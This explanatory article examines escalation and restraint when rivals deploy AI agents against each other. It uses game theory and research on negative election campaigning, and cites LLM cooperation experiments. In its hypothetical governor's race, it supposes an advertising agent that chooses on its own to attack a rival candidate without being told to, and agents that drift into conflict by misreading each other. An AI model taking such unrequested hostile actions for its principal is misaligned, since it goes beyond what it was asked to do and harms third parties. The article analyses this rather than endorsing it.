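# Escalation and restraint when rivals use AI agents against each other

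## What is at stake when rivals set AI agents against each other, and when does holding back pay?

Political campaigns, companies and states now delegate parts of their contests with rivals to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. An agent might write and place advertisements, change a shop's prices in response to a competitor's, or search a network for weaknesses. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of agents built on large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots), distinguishes an agent that works for one principal, with that principal's objectives and limits, from a central chatbot that aims to serve every user. When two rivals both use agents, what each agent achieves depends partly on the other side's agent.

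Most of the terms for analyzing when such rivals fight and when they hold back come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Two campaigns and their agents

Suppose two candidates, Alvarez and Brandt, are running for governor. Each campaign gives an AI agent a budget, access to its advertising accounts and the goal of winning undecided voters. For some weeks both agents run only positive advertisements. Then Alvarez's agent starts running advertisements about Brandt's unpaid taxes. This is negative campaigning, which means criticising an electoral opponent instead of promoting oneself. Here it is also an escalation, a move to a more harmful or less limited way of competing than those used so far.

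Retaliation means attacking a rival in response to that rival's attack, as Brandt's agent would do if it answered with advertisements about Alvarez's own record. Retaliation need not escalate the contest. Those advertisements would keep it at the level Alvarez's agent had already reached, whereas a faked recording of Alvarez would escalate it. Restraint means not using a harmful tactic that is available and would bring a short-term gain. A campaign does not show restraint if it stays quiet because it has nothing damaging on its rival or expects an attack to backfire at once. Defecting means attacking or breaking a limit while the other side holds back, as Alvarez's agent did.

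The tax advertisements could have come about in several ways. Alvarez's staff may have ordered them. Or the staff may have asked only for more undecided voters, and the agent, finding that attacks won voters over, chose to attack without being told to. The conflict may also have started without anyone choosing it. Suppose each campaign told its agent to match the sharpest line in the other's advertising. Brandt's agent mistakes a mild comparison of tax plans for criticism and answers a little more sharply, and Alvarez's agent does the same. After a few dozen exchanges the two are in open conflict, though each reply was a defensible response to the one before.

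How the attack could have been prevented depends on how it came about. A threat of retaliation can stop an ordered attack, because whoever orders it weighs the gain against the likely response. If the agent chose to attack unasked, the threat works only indirectly, by giving Alvarez's staff a reason to write tighter instructions beforehand. Where the agents drift, readiness to retaliate is part of the problem, and a pause or a shared understanding of what counts as an attack would do more good. Brandt's staff, however, see the same advertisements in all these cases and can't tell from them who, if anyone, ordered the attack. This limits monitoring, which is how well each side can see what the other did and on whose orders. The agents' mistakes and the speed at which they answer each other make it even harder to find out.

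### Choosing an agent is already a move

When two rival campaigns use AI agents to place advertisements, each campaign first picks a model, writes its instructions and decides which tools to attach. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat these decisions as a game in their own right. The players are the principals (here, the campaigns), the moves are the agents they could deploy, and the payoffs are what each principal receives after the agents have interacted.

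In a worked example by Madmon and Tennenholtz, two parties send agents to bargain over a contract. Each party picks either a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and one party can add a tool that looks up market prices and shifts bargaining power its way. The cheap model is the better choice for either party whatever the other does, and the party that can add the tool gains by doing so. Both end with a payoff of 3.90. Had both chosen the strong model without the tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23. One party's loss is tiny, and Madmon and Tennenholtz picked the numbers themselves, so the example shows only that two parties can each choose the best agent for themselves and both end up worse off than under a different pair of choices.

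Experiments suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with downloadable weights against one another in five games. One was Chicken, where each player either dares or gives way, and both do worst if both dare. The mid-sized Granite 4.1 model dared in 96 percent of rounds, while the smaller and larger Granite 4.1 models never did. Against this set of opponents, the mid-sized model scored lower, with 69.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 87.5 and 87.3 for the other two. Across the five games, model size correlated only weakly with payoff (0.37), so a buyer could not have relied on it as a guide.

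Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found a comparable spread among 25 models from seven developers. In a ten-round game in which each side could cooperate or defect, the share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over successive generations of OpenAI's smaller models, but rose among Google's. A campaign that accepts its supplier's upgrade could therefore replace a restrained agent with an aggressive one without anyone on its staff deciding to. The games were abstract and played for points, so the percentages are not forecasts of how often an agent would attack a candidate. The differences between models are more likely to carry over to campaigns than the percentages themselves.

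Whether to use an agent at all is also a strategic question. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers experiments on delegation, handing decisions to an agent can act as a commitment. A person who has fixed the agent's behaviour in advance cannot change it mid-game, so anger at the other side's moves has less effect. The same review notes research in which delegation led people to behave more selfishly and even to cheat. A commitment can restrain a rival only if the rival can see and believe that it limits the other side's later choices, so an agent's private instructions are not enough.

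### The prisoner's dilemma

Now let Alvarez and Brandt each decide, week by week, whether to attack. Four payoffs describe a single week for either side. T, the temptation, is the payoff for attacking a rival who holds back. R, the reward, goes to each side when both hold back. P, the punishment, goes to each when both attack. S, the "sucker's" payoff, goes to a side that holds back while its rival attacks. If T > R > P > S, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. A common choice of numbers is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives the following payoffs, Alvarez's first in each cell:

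| | Brandt holds back | Brandt attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alvarez holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alvarez attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Brandt holds back, Alvarez gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If Brandt attacks, Alvarez gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Alvarez does better by attacking either way, and so does Brandt. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

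In a repeated game, unlike a single week of play, the same players can react to earlier moves, so an attack this week may lower the attacker's payoff in later weeks. How much that later loss matters now depends on the discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next week's payoff relative to this week's. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the game will end before next week. In laboratory experiments, δ is usually just the probability that the game continues for another round.

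Suppose Brandt adopts permanent retaliation, which game theorists call the grim trigger: hold back until Alvarez attacks, then attack every week from then on. If Alvarez holds back throughout, the total payoff is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If Alvarez attacks now, the campaign collects T once and P in every later week:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

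δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At 0.5, restraint and attacking are each worth 6 to Alvarez. At 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and attacking 6.5; at 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and attacking about 5.7. When the condition holds for both campaigns and both follow the grim trigger, they are in a restraint equilibrium, meaning that each side holds back because attacking would leave it worse off, given how the other would respond. Brandt's threat is also believable, because once each side expects the other to attack every week, stopping alone would lower a side's payoff from 1 to 0.

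Permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment, so 0.5 is the lowest δ that can sustain restraint with these payoffs. Milder responses require more patience. If both sides attack for a while after a defection and then return to restraint, the defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each week of attacks. If the attacks last one week, the loss is 2δ, which is always less than 2, so with these payoffs a campaign that threatens only a single measured reply won't deter defection. If they last two weeks, δ + δ² must reach 1, which requires a δ of about 0.62. Permanent retaliation deters at a lower δ, but a campaign that threatens it will also retaliate endlessly over a misunderstanding.

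S does not appear in the condition, because the derivation takes it for granted that Brandt starts out holding back. Alvarez may not be so sure. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, set out a stricter test for this kind of doubt. Let Alvarez think it equally likely that Brandt follows the grim trigger and that Brandt will attack from the first week regardless. Restraint is then the better bet only if

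δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S),

which comes to 3/5, or 0.6. The worse it is to hold back alone, the higher this bar rises.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 people making 157,170 choices. By the seventh game, 49 percent cooperated in the opening round where δ met the basic condition, against 14 percent where it did not. The figure was 56 percent where δ also met the stricter test. The theory thus predicts fairly well where cooperation will fail, but much less well where it will succeed. In one experiment, the basic condition held but the loss from cooperating alone was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, and hardly anyone cooperated. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium however patient the two sides are, so two campaigns can meet the basic condition and still fight from the first week because each expects the other to.

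### What a fixed election day does to restraint

The derivation assumed that there is always some chance of another week, but an election has a fixed date. In the last week before it, neither Alvarez nor Brandt can punish the other later, so both face the one-week game and attack. In the week before that, each knows that the other will attack in the final week whatever happens now, so holding back gains them nothing and both attack then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, back to the start of the campaign. Game theorists call this backward induction. Taken strictly, it rules out restraint in every week of a contest whose length both sides know, however much they care about the future.

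People cooperate less when they know which round is the last, but some still cooperate. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), 390 students played variants of the prisoner's dilemma, including two with the same expected length. One lasted exactly four rounds. The other had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, decided by rolling a four-sided die, so it lasted four rounds on average. In the first round, 34.6 percent cooperated in the fixed-length game and 46.2 percent in the open-ended one. By the fourth round, the figures were 10.6 and 34.6 percent, so the gap had grown from 11.6 to 24 percentage points.

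In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), participants played the same fixed-length game up to thirty times with changing partners. Over time, most settled on cooperating up to a chosen round, as long as the other player did, and attacking after it. The best response to a player who will attack in round eight is to attack in round seven, and the first attack did come earlier as the games went on, as backward induction implies. But the shift was slow. In the eight-round version with the milder temptation to attack, close to 90 percent still cooperated in the opening round near the end of the session, and simulations fitted to the data suggest that some cooperation would persist even after long experience.

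How AI agents respond to a known final round depends on the model. Affonso had models play ten-round prisoner's dilemma games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and told them the number of rounds in the prompt. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, well above the 10 to 20 percent typical of people. GPT-5 Nano barely cooperated in any round, so its cooperation had little room to fall at the end. Affonso could not tell whether Claude kept cooperating because of something like a preference for cooperation or because it failed to apply backward induction. The difference matters for a rival campaign because better reasoning in a later version could correct the failure without changing the preference.

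*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages* proves that cooperation becomes possible again as soon as the number of rounds falls even slightly short of being common knowledge. (Something is common knowledge when both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end.) Election dates come close to being common knowledge. The last moment at which an attack can still change votes is less certain, especially where many people vote early, and so is whether the people behind the campaigns will face each other again. A candidate in a final race has no later round in which to fear retaliation, but parties and consultants usually do. On this reasoning, restraint between Alvarez and Brandt should be weakest in the closing days. It should also be weaker where the candidates alone control the agents than where a party with future elections to fight controls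 them.

### The security dilemma

Rivals may attack deliberately to gain an advantage, but they can also end up fighting when neither wants to, because each fears the other. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In the standard definition, from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but a navy of that size was bound to threaten any other country with a coast, trade or colonies.

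The campaigns could reach that point without any attack. Brandt's staff, worried about a smear, tell their agent to collect everything on Alvarez's past and keep replies ready for immediate release, which they regard as defence. Alvarez's staff notice the searches and see preparations for an attack, since a file for rebuttals and a file for smears contain much the same documents. They start their own file and perhaps decide to publish first, and Brandt's staff then feel their worry was justified. On Jervis's account, the dilemma is sharpest when defensive measures look like offensive ones and striking first brings an advantage. Both conditions seem plausible for material about an opponent, which is as useful in an opening attack as in a reply.

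Jervis uses a different game, the Stag Hunt, to separate this fear from the greed in the prisoner's dilemma. Several hunters can catch a stag if all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit, and then the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so nobody is tempted to exploit the rest. Cooperation can still collapse, because a hunter who suspects that another is about to leave does better to leave first. In terms of the payoffs above, R is now larger than T, and players defect only to avoid S.

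A 1903 British army memorandum shows how easily planners can overlook mutual restraint. It weighed whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. It considered Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, in which case Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". It recommended building and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

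Jervis uses the four payoffs to derive what makes cooperation more likely: larger gains from mutual restraint, smaller gains from exploiting a rival, a smaller loss for the side caught holding back alone, greater losses from mutual conflict, and anything that raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. A state is in the best position if it could survive a betrayal but would lose heavily if cooperation broke down. Such a state can wait and see before it reacts. A campaign with a loyal base and a quick press office is in that position when it faces a smear. A little-known candidate whom one bad story could finish has more reason to strike at the first ambiguous sign of an attack.

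Making conflict more damaging helps only up to a point. If mutual attack becomes the worst outcome, below even S, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma into Chicken. A side that convinces its rival that it will attack regardless can then force the rival to give way, because the rival prefers S to mutual attack. The Granite model that dared in nearly every round would be frightening to face in this game, and two such agents facing each other would be a disaster for both principals.

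### Contests with nothing to share

All of this depends on both sides preferring mutual restraint to mutual attack. That preference is not obvious in an election, since only one candidate can win. A contest is zero-sum, or more generally constant-sum, when whatever one side gains, the other loses.

Suppose the governorship is worth 10 points to either candidate and each has an even chance of winning, so both expect 5. If a one-sided attack raises the attacker's chance to 60 percent, then T = 6 and S = 4. If the effects cancel when both attack, the chances return to even, so R = 5 and P = 5. Attacking is still the better choice whatever the rival does, but mutual attack leaves nobody worse off than mutual restraint would, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The condition for restraint becomes δ ≥ (6 − 5) / (6 − 5) = 1, which no campaign with any doubt about the future can meet. If the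 campaigns are unequal and Alvarez would do better in a dirty race than in a clean one, Brandt would do better in a clean one by the same amount, so Alvarez has no reason to agree to it. In a strictly zero-sum contest, no pact can make both sides better off.

Any pact must therefore rest on losses that both sides suffer when they fight. The most obvious loss is money, since both campaigns pay for attacks and responses that leave the race level, just as the two railways would have cancelled out. Both also lose reputation if voters come to think less of both candidates. Public trust suffers too, and the winner has to govern people who have spent months hearing that both candidates are crooks. Suppose mutual attack costs each side a total of c, so that P = 5 − c. The threshold for δ becomes 1 / (1 + c), which is 0.91 when c is 0.1, a hundredth of the value of the office, and 0.67 when c is 0.5.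 If c rises above 1, the campaigns are playing Chicken. Small shared losses can thus sustain restraint only between very patient rivals, which rules out a campaign that expects to disband on election day.

Some early experiments accidentally came close to testing what happens when only winning counts. In studies from 1978 and 1983, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan gave a prize to the best player instead of paying participants in proportion to their points. Dal Bó later observed that this turned the supposed prisoner's dilemma into a constant-sum game. In the 1978 study, cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 percent as the chance of another round went from about 0.1 to 0.9. Inexperience alone may account for this result, since the participants were beginners facing a pre-programmed opponent. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate a similarly weak response among first-time players paid by the point, with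 cooperation rising by about 13 percentage points, compared with 17 in the original study.

Someone has to write down what counts as a payoff for an AI agent. Alvarez's staff may care about the budget, the candidate's good name and the state of politics in the years after the election. If they tell their agent only to maximise the lead in the polls, its goal includes none of these concerns. A lead is also zero-sum, since any gain for Alvarez is an equal loss for Brandt. Two campaigns that would both welcome a truce can therefore end up using agents whose instructions give it no value.

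## Do election campaigns answer attacks with attacks?

The repeated game between Alvarez and Brandt relies on the threat of a reply. Brandt must be ready to answer an attack, and Alvarez must weigh the expected reply before attacking. Political scientists have often measured how candidates react to attacks, but they have rarely studied whether the prospect of a reaction deters attacks.

Consultants generally tell their clients to hit back. *When Primary Campaigns Go Negative*, a study of contests for US party nominations, quotes the advice "If attacked hit back even harder", which taken literally is advice to escalate. American candidates do seem to retaliate. Damore (2002), in *Candidate Strategy and the Decision to Go Negative*, found that an opponent's attacks are one of the things that drive candidates to attack, as did Druckman, Kifer and Parkin (2010) in a study of congressional campaign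 websites. Lau and Pomper (2004), in *Negative Campaigning*, reached a similar conclusion from US Senate elections between 1992 and 2002. They had earlier estimated that in the Senate races of 1988 to 1998, a candidate's negativity rose almost one for one with the opponent's.

Studies of this kind often compare each candidate's total attacks over a whole campaign, which can be misleading. Two candidates may both turn negative because their race is close, and their totals will then match even if neither is responding to the other. The totals also don't show who attacked first.

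### Austrian parties, hour by hour

Dolezal, Ennser-Jedenastik and Müller (2016), in *Negative Campaigning and the Logic of Retaliation in Multiparty Competition*, addressed this problem by tracking when parties attacked each other. They collected 6,750 press releases that Austrian parties and their candidates issued in the last six weeks before the general elections of 2002, 2006 and 2008. Press releases carry an exact time, and parties control their wording and can issue them quickly in response to a rival. Posters and newspaper advertisements, by contrast, often run unchanged for days or weeks.

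Coders marked each statement about another party or politician as positive, neutral or negative. Any criticism of a competitor counted as an attack, from mild policy disagreement to smears. The researchers then arranged the parties in directed pairs, treating the Greens' attacks on the Social Democrats separately from the Social Democrats' attacks on the Greens. The four parties of 2002 make 12 pairs, and the five parties of the later elections make 20. The researchers recorded whether the first party in each pair attacked the second during each hour from 8 a.m. to midnight. This let them test whether a party was more likely to attack a rival that had attacked it in the previous hour.

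It was more likely in all three elections:

| Election | Press releases | Share with an attack | Chance of attacking a given rival in an hour | Same chance if that rival attacked in the previous hour | Rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2,048 | 40.7% | 4.4% | 7.8% | 80% |
| 2006 | 2,251 | 50.1% | 3.9% | 5.4% | 47% |
| 2008 | 2,451 | 40.3% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 53% |

The rise in the odds looks much larger than the rise in the chance. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In 2002 the odds of a counterattack rose from about 1-to-22 to about 1-to-12, a large relative increase, but a counterattack remained unlikely. About 8 in 100 attacks were followed by a counterattack in the next hour, and more than half of those counterattacks would probably have come anyway.

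Parties may have answered some of the other 92 attacks too. The method misses replies within the same clock hour, such as an answer at 11:40 to an attack at 11:15, and replies that took until the afternoon or the next morning. It also doesn't show whether a counterattack dealt with the original accusation. Dolezal and colleagues didn't require this, because consultants often advise candidates to change the subject when they hit back. The hourly figures are therefore good evidence that some parties react within an hour or two, but they don't reliably show how many attacks eventually get an answer.

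Other influences were at least as strong. In 2002 and 2008, the odds of an attack roughly doubled on days when the leaders of the two parties met in a televised debate. Parties also tended to ignore much smaller rivals. In the 2008 campaign, the Social Democrats and the People's Party attacked each other far more than other pairs did, even though they were coalition partners. Their coalition had broken down, which is why they held the election early.

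### Why answer with an attack?

Brandt could respond to the advertisements about unpaid taxes with a cheerful one about schools. Dolezal and colleagues give two reasons why a counterattack might be better. First, elections are zero-sum, so candidates care about their standing relative to their rivals. Second, people have a negativity bias, so they give bad information more weight than good information. They are also more likely to believe bad information. If Alvarez's attack widens the gap between the candidates, praise for Brandt will close less of it than an equally strong attack on Alvarez. Journalists also find conflict more newsworthy, so the advertisement about schools may get hardly any coverage.

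This argument explains attacks better than it explains retaliation. In the constant-sum example from the previous section, attacking added 10 percentage points to a candidate's chance of winning whether or not the other side attacked. If attacks work this way, Brandt should have been attacking from the beginning, and Alvarez's advertisements don't change Brandt's incentive to attack. Retaliation makes sense as a separate behaviour only if being attacked reduces the downside of attacking or increases its benefit.

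A candidate may face less backlash for attacking after being attacked. Dolezal and colleagues note that voters and the media tend to regard a counterattack as more legitimate than a first strike. Suppose an attack gains a candidate 10 points before any backlash, and the backlash takes away 12 points if the attack was unprovoked but only 6 if it was a reply. Each candidate would then lose 2 points overall by attacking first and gain 4 by replying, so each has reason to wait, and to reply if attacked. Being attacked can also increase the benefit of attacking if silence would make the target look weak.

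Either way, the reasoning assumes that attacks hurt their targets more than the attackers. Dolezal and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence of a net benefit, but their explanation requires only that politicians believe there is one, whether or not attacks win votes.

### More than two rivals

When several parties compete, the target of an attack can also attack a third party. In Austria, an attack raised the odds of this by 38 percent in 2002 and 34 percent in 2008. The 2006 estimate was 18 percent, which could be due to chance. The probability of such an attack rose from about 12.5 to about 15 percent, so this pattern was weaker than direct retaliation.

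A party may have good reasons to answer an attack by attacking a different party. A large party gains little by fighting a small one and may prefer to attack its main competitor. A party that expects to need the attacker as a coalition partner may want to spare it. But a redirected answer does almost nothing to deter attacks, because the attacker suffers no harm in return.

A Dutch study by De Nooy and Kleinnijenhuis (2013) found that politicians did not retaliate directly but attacked the allies of those who had attacked them. Dolezal and colleagues suspect that the two studies' results differ partly because the Dutch study counted individuals instead of parties. When a backbencher attacks a minister, the minister is unlikely to answer personally, since that would raise the backbencher's standing. If a party colleague answers instead, the response counts as a counterattack only under the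 Austrian method. This weakens the Dutch evidence against retaliation, but the two studies still leave it unclear how often attackers in multiparty systems face retaliation.

Additional rivals also reduce the gain from attacking. Suppose a third candidate, Costa, enters the race for governor. Alvarez's advertisements will now drive some of Brandt's voters to Costa, who paid nothing for the advertisements. Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, looked for this spillover in US primaries for the House, the Senate and governorships. Primaries suit this test because the number of candidates varies, while US general elections are nearly always between two candidates.

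In 343 primaries from 2002, 2004 and 2008, advertisements were more than twice as likely to be negative when only two serious candidates were running. Races with two candidates had two to four times the rate of negative advertising of races with four, depending on the measure. In races with five or more, almost no advertisements consisted only of attacks. Gandhi and colleagues also checked whether crowded races attract different kinds of candidates. The candidates were similar in age, education and occupation, and the main result held after adjusting for a small difference in political experience.

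Brazilian court records also provide evidence on this question, for a more extreme kind of attack. Brazilian law gives a candidate or party a right of reply to slanderous, defamatory or false accusations. The victim answers in the medium that carried the attack, at the attacker's expense. For a television advertisement, the attacker must give up the same amount of airtime. For a Facebook post, the reply must go on the attacker's own page and stay up at least twice as long as the accusation did. A local electoral judge has to rule within 72 hours. In *Electoral Campaign Attacks*, Nakaguma and Souza (2022) used right-of-reply lawsuits to identify who attacked whom in 10,461 mayoral races in 2012 and 2016.

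The researchers found an attack in 5.4 percent of directed pairs of candidates in two-way races, 2.8 percent in three-way races, and 1.8 percent in races with four or more candidates. The lower rates in larger fields are compatible with candidates attacking just as much but spreading their attacks across more opponents. Multiplying each rate by the number of opponents gives 5.4 rivals attacked per 100 candidates in two-way races, 5.6 in three-way races, and 5.4 in four-way races, if the rate for four or more candidates applies to races with exactly four.

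The same data also support the spillover explanation more directly. The top two candidates were less likely to attack each other where the third-placed candidate was stronger, even after Nakaguma and Souza adjusted for differences between towns and candidates. Candidates mostly attacked rivals who were ahead of them. Under the ordinary single-round system, the second-placed candidate was the most aggressive and the leader received the most attacks. In towns with more than 200,000 registered voters, where the top two go on to a runoff, third-placed candidates were markedly more aggressive, presumably because finishing second would put them in the runoff.

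These records include only attacks that led to a lawsuit. They show whether one candidate attacked another at any time in the campaign, but not reliably how often or in what order, so they provide very little evidence about whether candidates answer attacks with attacks.

A candidate who stays positive because attacking would mostly help Costa gives up little, so this is not really restraint. The same spillover also weakens retaliation. If Alvarez attacks anyway, Brandt's counterattack will also send some voters to Costa, and Brandt may decide that punishing Alvarez isn't worth the money.

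### Does one attack cause the next?

A cause has to come before its effect, so the hourly order of the Austrian press releases is better evidence that attacks prompt attacks than matching totals are. It still isn't proof, because two parties can separately react to the same event within an hour.

Dolezal and colleagues ruled out several such explanations. They adjusted for televised debates, lasting differences between pairs of parties, and the time of day, since parties issue most of their releases during working hours. They also found that a party was more likely to attack a rival after that rival had attacked it, while attacks by other parties had no reliable effect. This suggests that the parties were responding to particular opponents, because if the whole campaign were simply growing more hostile, attacks by other parties should have had the same effect.

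The check can't rule out that a dispute between just two parties prompted both to attack. If the Greens and the Freedom Party clash over a vote in parliament at ten o'clock, both may publish critical statements by noon that they drafted independently. An attack by one party was also sometimes followed by attacks on others, but this is as consistent with a general rise in hostility as with deliberate redirection.

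News coverage is one shared influence that the Austrian analysis does not measure. *Who let the dogs out?* examines how it affected television advertising in 248 races for the US House of Representatives in 2000, 2002 and 2004, over the 69 days before each election. On days with little newspaper coverage, 55 percent of advertising was negative, compared with 62 percent on days with a lot. This difference alone could also mean that negative advertisements attract reporters.

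To isolate the effect of coverage on candidates, the study uses events that take newspaper space away from politics without giving a candidate any obvious reason to change tone, such as a local major-league game, a hurricane or a mass killing. It also uses differences among newspaper chains in how much they cover elections and when. Economists call such outside influences instrumental variables. On days when candidates advertised, an estimated 50 percent of their advertising was negative if the press ignored the race and 67 percent if it paid attention, which typically meant going from no articles a day to ten.

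This is likely because newspapers repeat negative advertisements more than positive ones. A candidate with a damaging advertisement ready gets more free publicity by waiting until reporters are watching. The opponent has the same incentive on the same day, so both may go negative at once, which looks just like retaliation to an outsider. These races took place before social media mattered, and the balance may be different now.

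After accounting for news coverage, the study finds that a candidate is only 3.5 percentage points more likely to run negative advertising if the opponent did so the day before. The association with the candidate's own tone the day before is 25 times as large, because campaigns that have gone negative tend to stay negative. The study uses instrumental variables only for news coverage, so the figure for the opponent is still a correlation.

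Small daily reactions can add up, however. Suppose Alvarez goes negative and stays negative, and Brandt's campaign behaves as these estimates predict. Brandt's chance of running a negative advertisement rises by 3.5 points on the next day. Most of that increase carries over to the day after, when Alvarez's continued attacks add another 3.5 points. After five days the total is about 14 points, and in the long run it approaches

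0.035 / (1 − 0.876) ≈ 0.28,

or 28 points, where 0.876 is the share of a day's negativity that carries over to the next. This is only an extrapolation, and it assumes that the 3.5 points reflect a real reaction. But it shows how campaigns could respond weakly from one day to the next and still end up with similar totals by election day. It also suggests that persistence may matter as much as provocation. A campaign that stopped attacking as readily as it started would never build up those 28 points.

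### Does the prospect of a reply hold anyone back?

An experiment can separate these influences by assigning them at random. *When do candidates “go negative”?* (Stier, Oschatz and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 853 candidates who had just stood in one of seven German state elections. The candidates read about two imaginary situations, each set a few days before an election, and chose the one in which they would be more likely to attack their opponent. The situations varied at random in six ways, including how often the opponent had attacked before and how likely a counterattack was. Each candidate made up to three choices, which gave 3,738 observations.

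Candidates picked 44 percent of the situations in which the opponent had never attacked them, 50 percent of those with occasional attacks and 56 percent of those with frequent ones. Being told that an attack would win rather than lose votes on balance had only a slightly larger effect, raising the share from 42 to 56 percent. The opponent's history of attacks was assigned at random, so no debate or news story could have produced the difference. This is the best evidence that attacks themselves provoke candidates to attack, at least in hypothetical situations.

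The likelihood of a counterattack made no difference for candidates as a group. They picked 50 percent of the situations with a high risk of counterattack and 50 percent of those with a low risk. Women were somewhat more cautious than men when a counterattack was likely.

If candidates think this way, deterrence is unlikely to work. Candidates who hit back when attacked but ignore the chance that their rivals will do the same still cause the harm of retaliation, but the threat of it doesn't restrain them.

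The experiment's design allows a milder reading. Each description stated whether attacking would gain or lose votes overall. A candidate who took that forecast to include the damage from a counterattack had no further reason to care how likely the counterattack was. The imaginary election was only days away, which is when the theory predicts that threats about the future lose their effect. The threat was also a single counterattack, which would not deter anyone in the previous section's numerical example either. Finally, candidates had to choose one of the two situations, so the experiment could not show whether they would have attacked in neither.

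Surveys suggest that candidates consider counterattacks but worry more about how voters will react. Maier, Stier and Oschatz (2022), in *Are candidates rational when it comes to negative campaigning?*, asked candidates in three German state elections what the disadvantages of attacking were. Thirty-seven percent named possible counterattacks, which ranked fourth behind putting off voters who dislike attacks (64 percent), looking bad themselves (52 percent) and mobilising the opponent's supporters (45 percent).

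Among candidates who thought attacking hurt them more than it helped, about 78 percent still attacked at least occasionally, compared with 96 percent of those who thought it helped more than it hurt. The question counted any criticism of another party or candidate as an attack, and it is hard to campaign without criticising anyone. Still, if expecting a net loss keeps only about one candidate in five from ever attacking, a threat that works by adding to the expected loss can't be very powerful.

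Nakaguma and Souza's model shows how much can depend on whether a candidate thinks one step ahead. In the version with two candidates, an attack moves a fixed share of the target's support to the attacker. The chance that candidate 1 beats candidate 2 is

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are their levels of support after any attacks. Suppose Alvarez starts with support of 2 and Brandt with 1.5, and an attack takes a fifth of the target's support. These numbers are only for illustration. The chances of winning are then as follows, with Alvarez's first:

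| | Brandt holds back | Brandt attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alvarez holds back | 62.2%, 37.8% | 42.6%, 57.4% |
| Alvarez attacks | 75.0%, 25.0% | 57.4%, 42.6% |

Alvarez, the leader, gains 12.8 points by attacking if Brandt holds back and 14.9 points if Brandt attacks. The gain is larger when Brandt attacks because the lead has shrunk. Brandt, the runner-up, gains 19.7 points by attacking if Alvarez holds back but only 17.6 if Alvarez attacks. Nakaguma and Souza prove that this ordering holds generally in their two-candidate model, and it matches their finding that runners-up attack more than leaders.

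Now suppose an attack costs as much as 14 points are worth. Alvarez would gain only 12.8 points by attacking if Brandt held back, so Alvarez will attack if Brandt does but not otherwise. Brandt gains more than 14 points by attacking, whatever Alvarez does. In Nakaguma and Souza's model the two decide at the same moment, so Alvarez expects Brandt to attack, and both do. Brandt ends up with 42.6 − 14 = 28.6, well below the 37.8 that mutual restraint would have brought, and Alvarez is worse off too.

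The result changes if Brandt moves first and knows how Alvarez will respond. Attacking then leaves Brandt with 28.6 and holding back with 37.8, so Brandt holds back. If Brandt overlooks the reply, Brandt expects 57.4 − 14 = 43.4 from attacking, and attacks. Alvarez behaves the same way in both cases, so the prospect of a reply deters Brandt only if Brandt anticipates it. Deterrence also works only in a narrow range, when the deduction for attacking is between 12.8 and 14.9 points. Below that range Alvarez attacks without provocation, and above it Alvarez doesn't respond to an attack.

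Successful deterrence is hard to find in records of real campaigns, because candidates don't issue press releases about attacks they considered and dropped. The Austrian parties also attacked in 40 to 50 percent of their releases, far beyond any restraint that threats might have protected. Studies of retaliation therefore mostly observe campaigns in which deterrence has already failed or nobody tried it. These studies support the assumption that rivals often hit back. The German experiment is the most direct test so far of whether expecting retaliation makes rivals hold back, and it found no effect.

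## What do attacks and counterattacks gain?

The payoffs in the repeated game between Alvarez and Brandt are based on the assumption that an attack wins votes. If it doesn't, neither campaign has a reason to attack first, and restraint can last without any threat of retaliation. Researchers have tested the assumption mostly by showing people advertisements and asking how they would vote.

### Damage to both candidates

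*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) pooled 294 findings from 111 studies. Each finding compared negative advertisements or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones. The paper put the results on one scale using d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. Positive numbers in the table favour the attacker. The adjusted figures give large studies more weight and correct for unreliable measurement.

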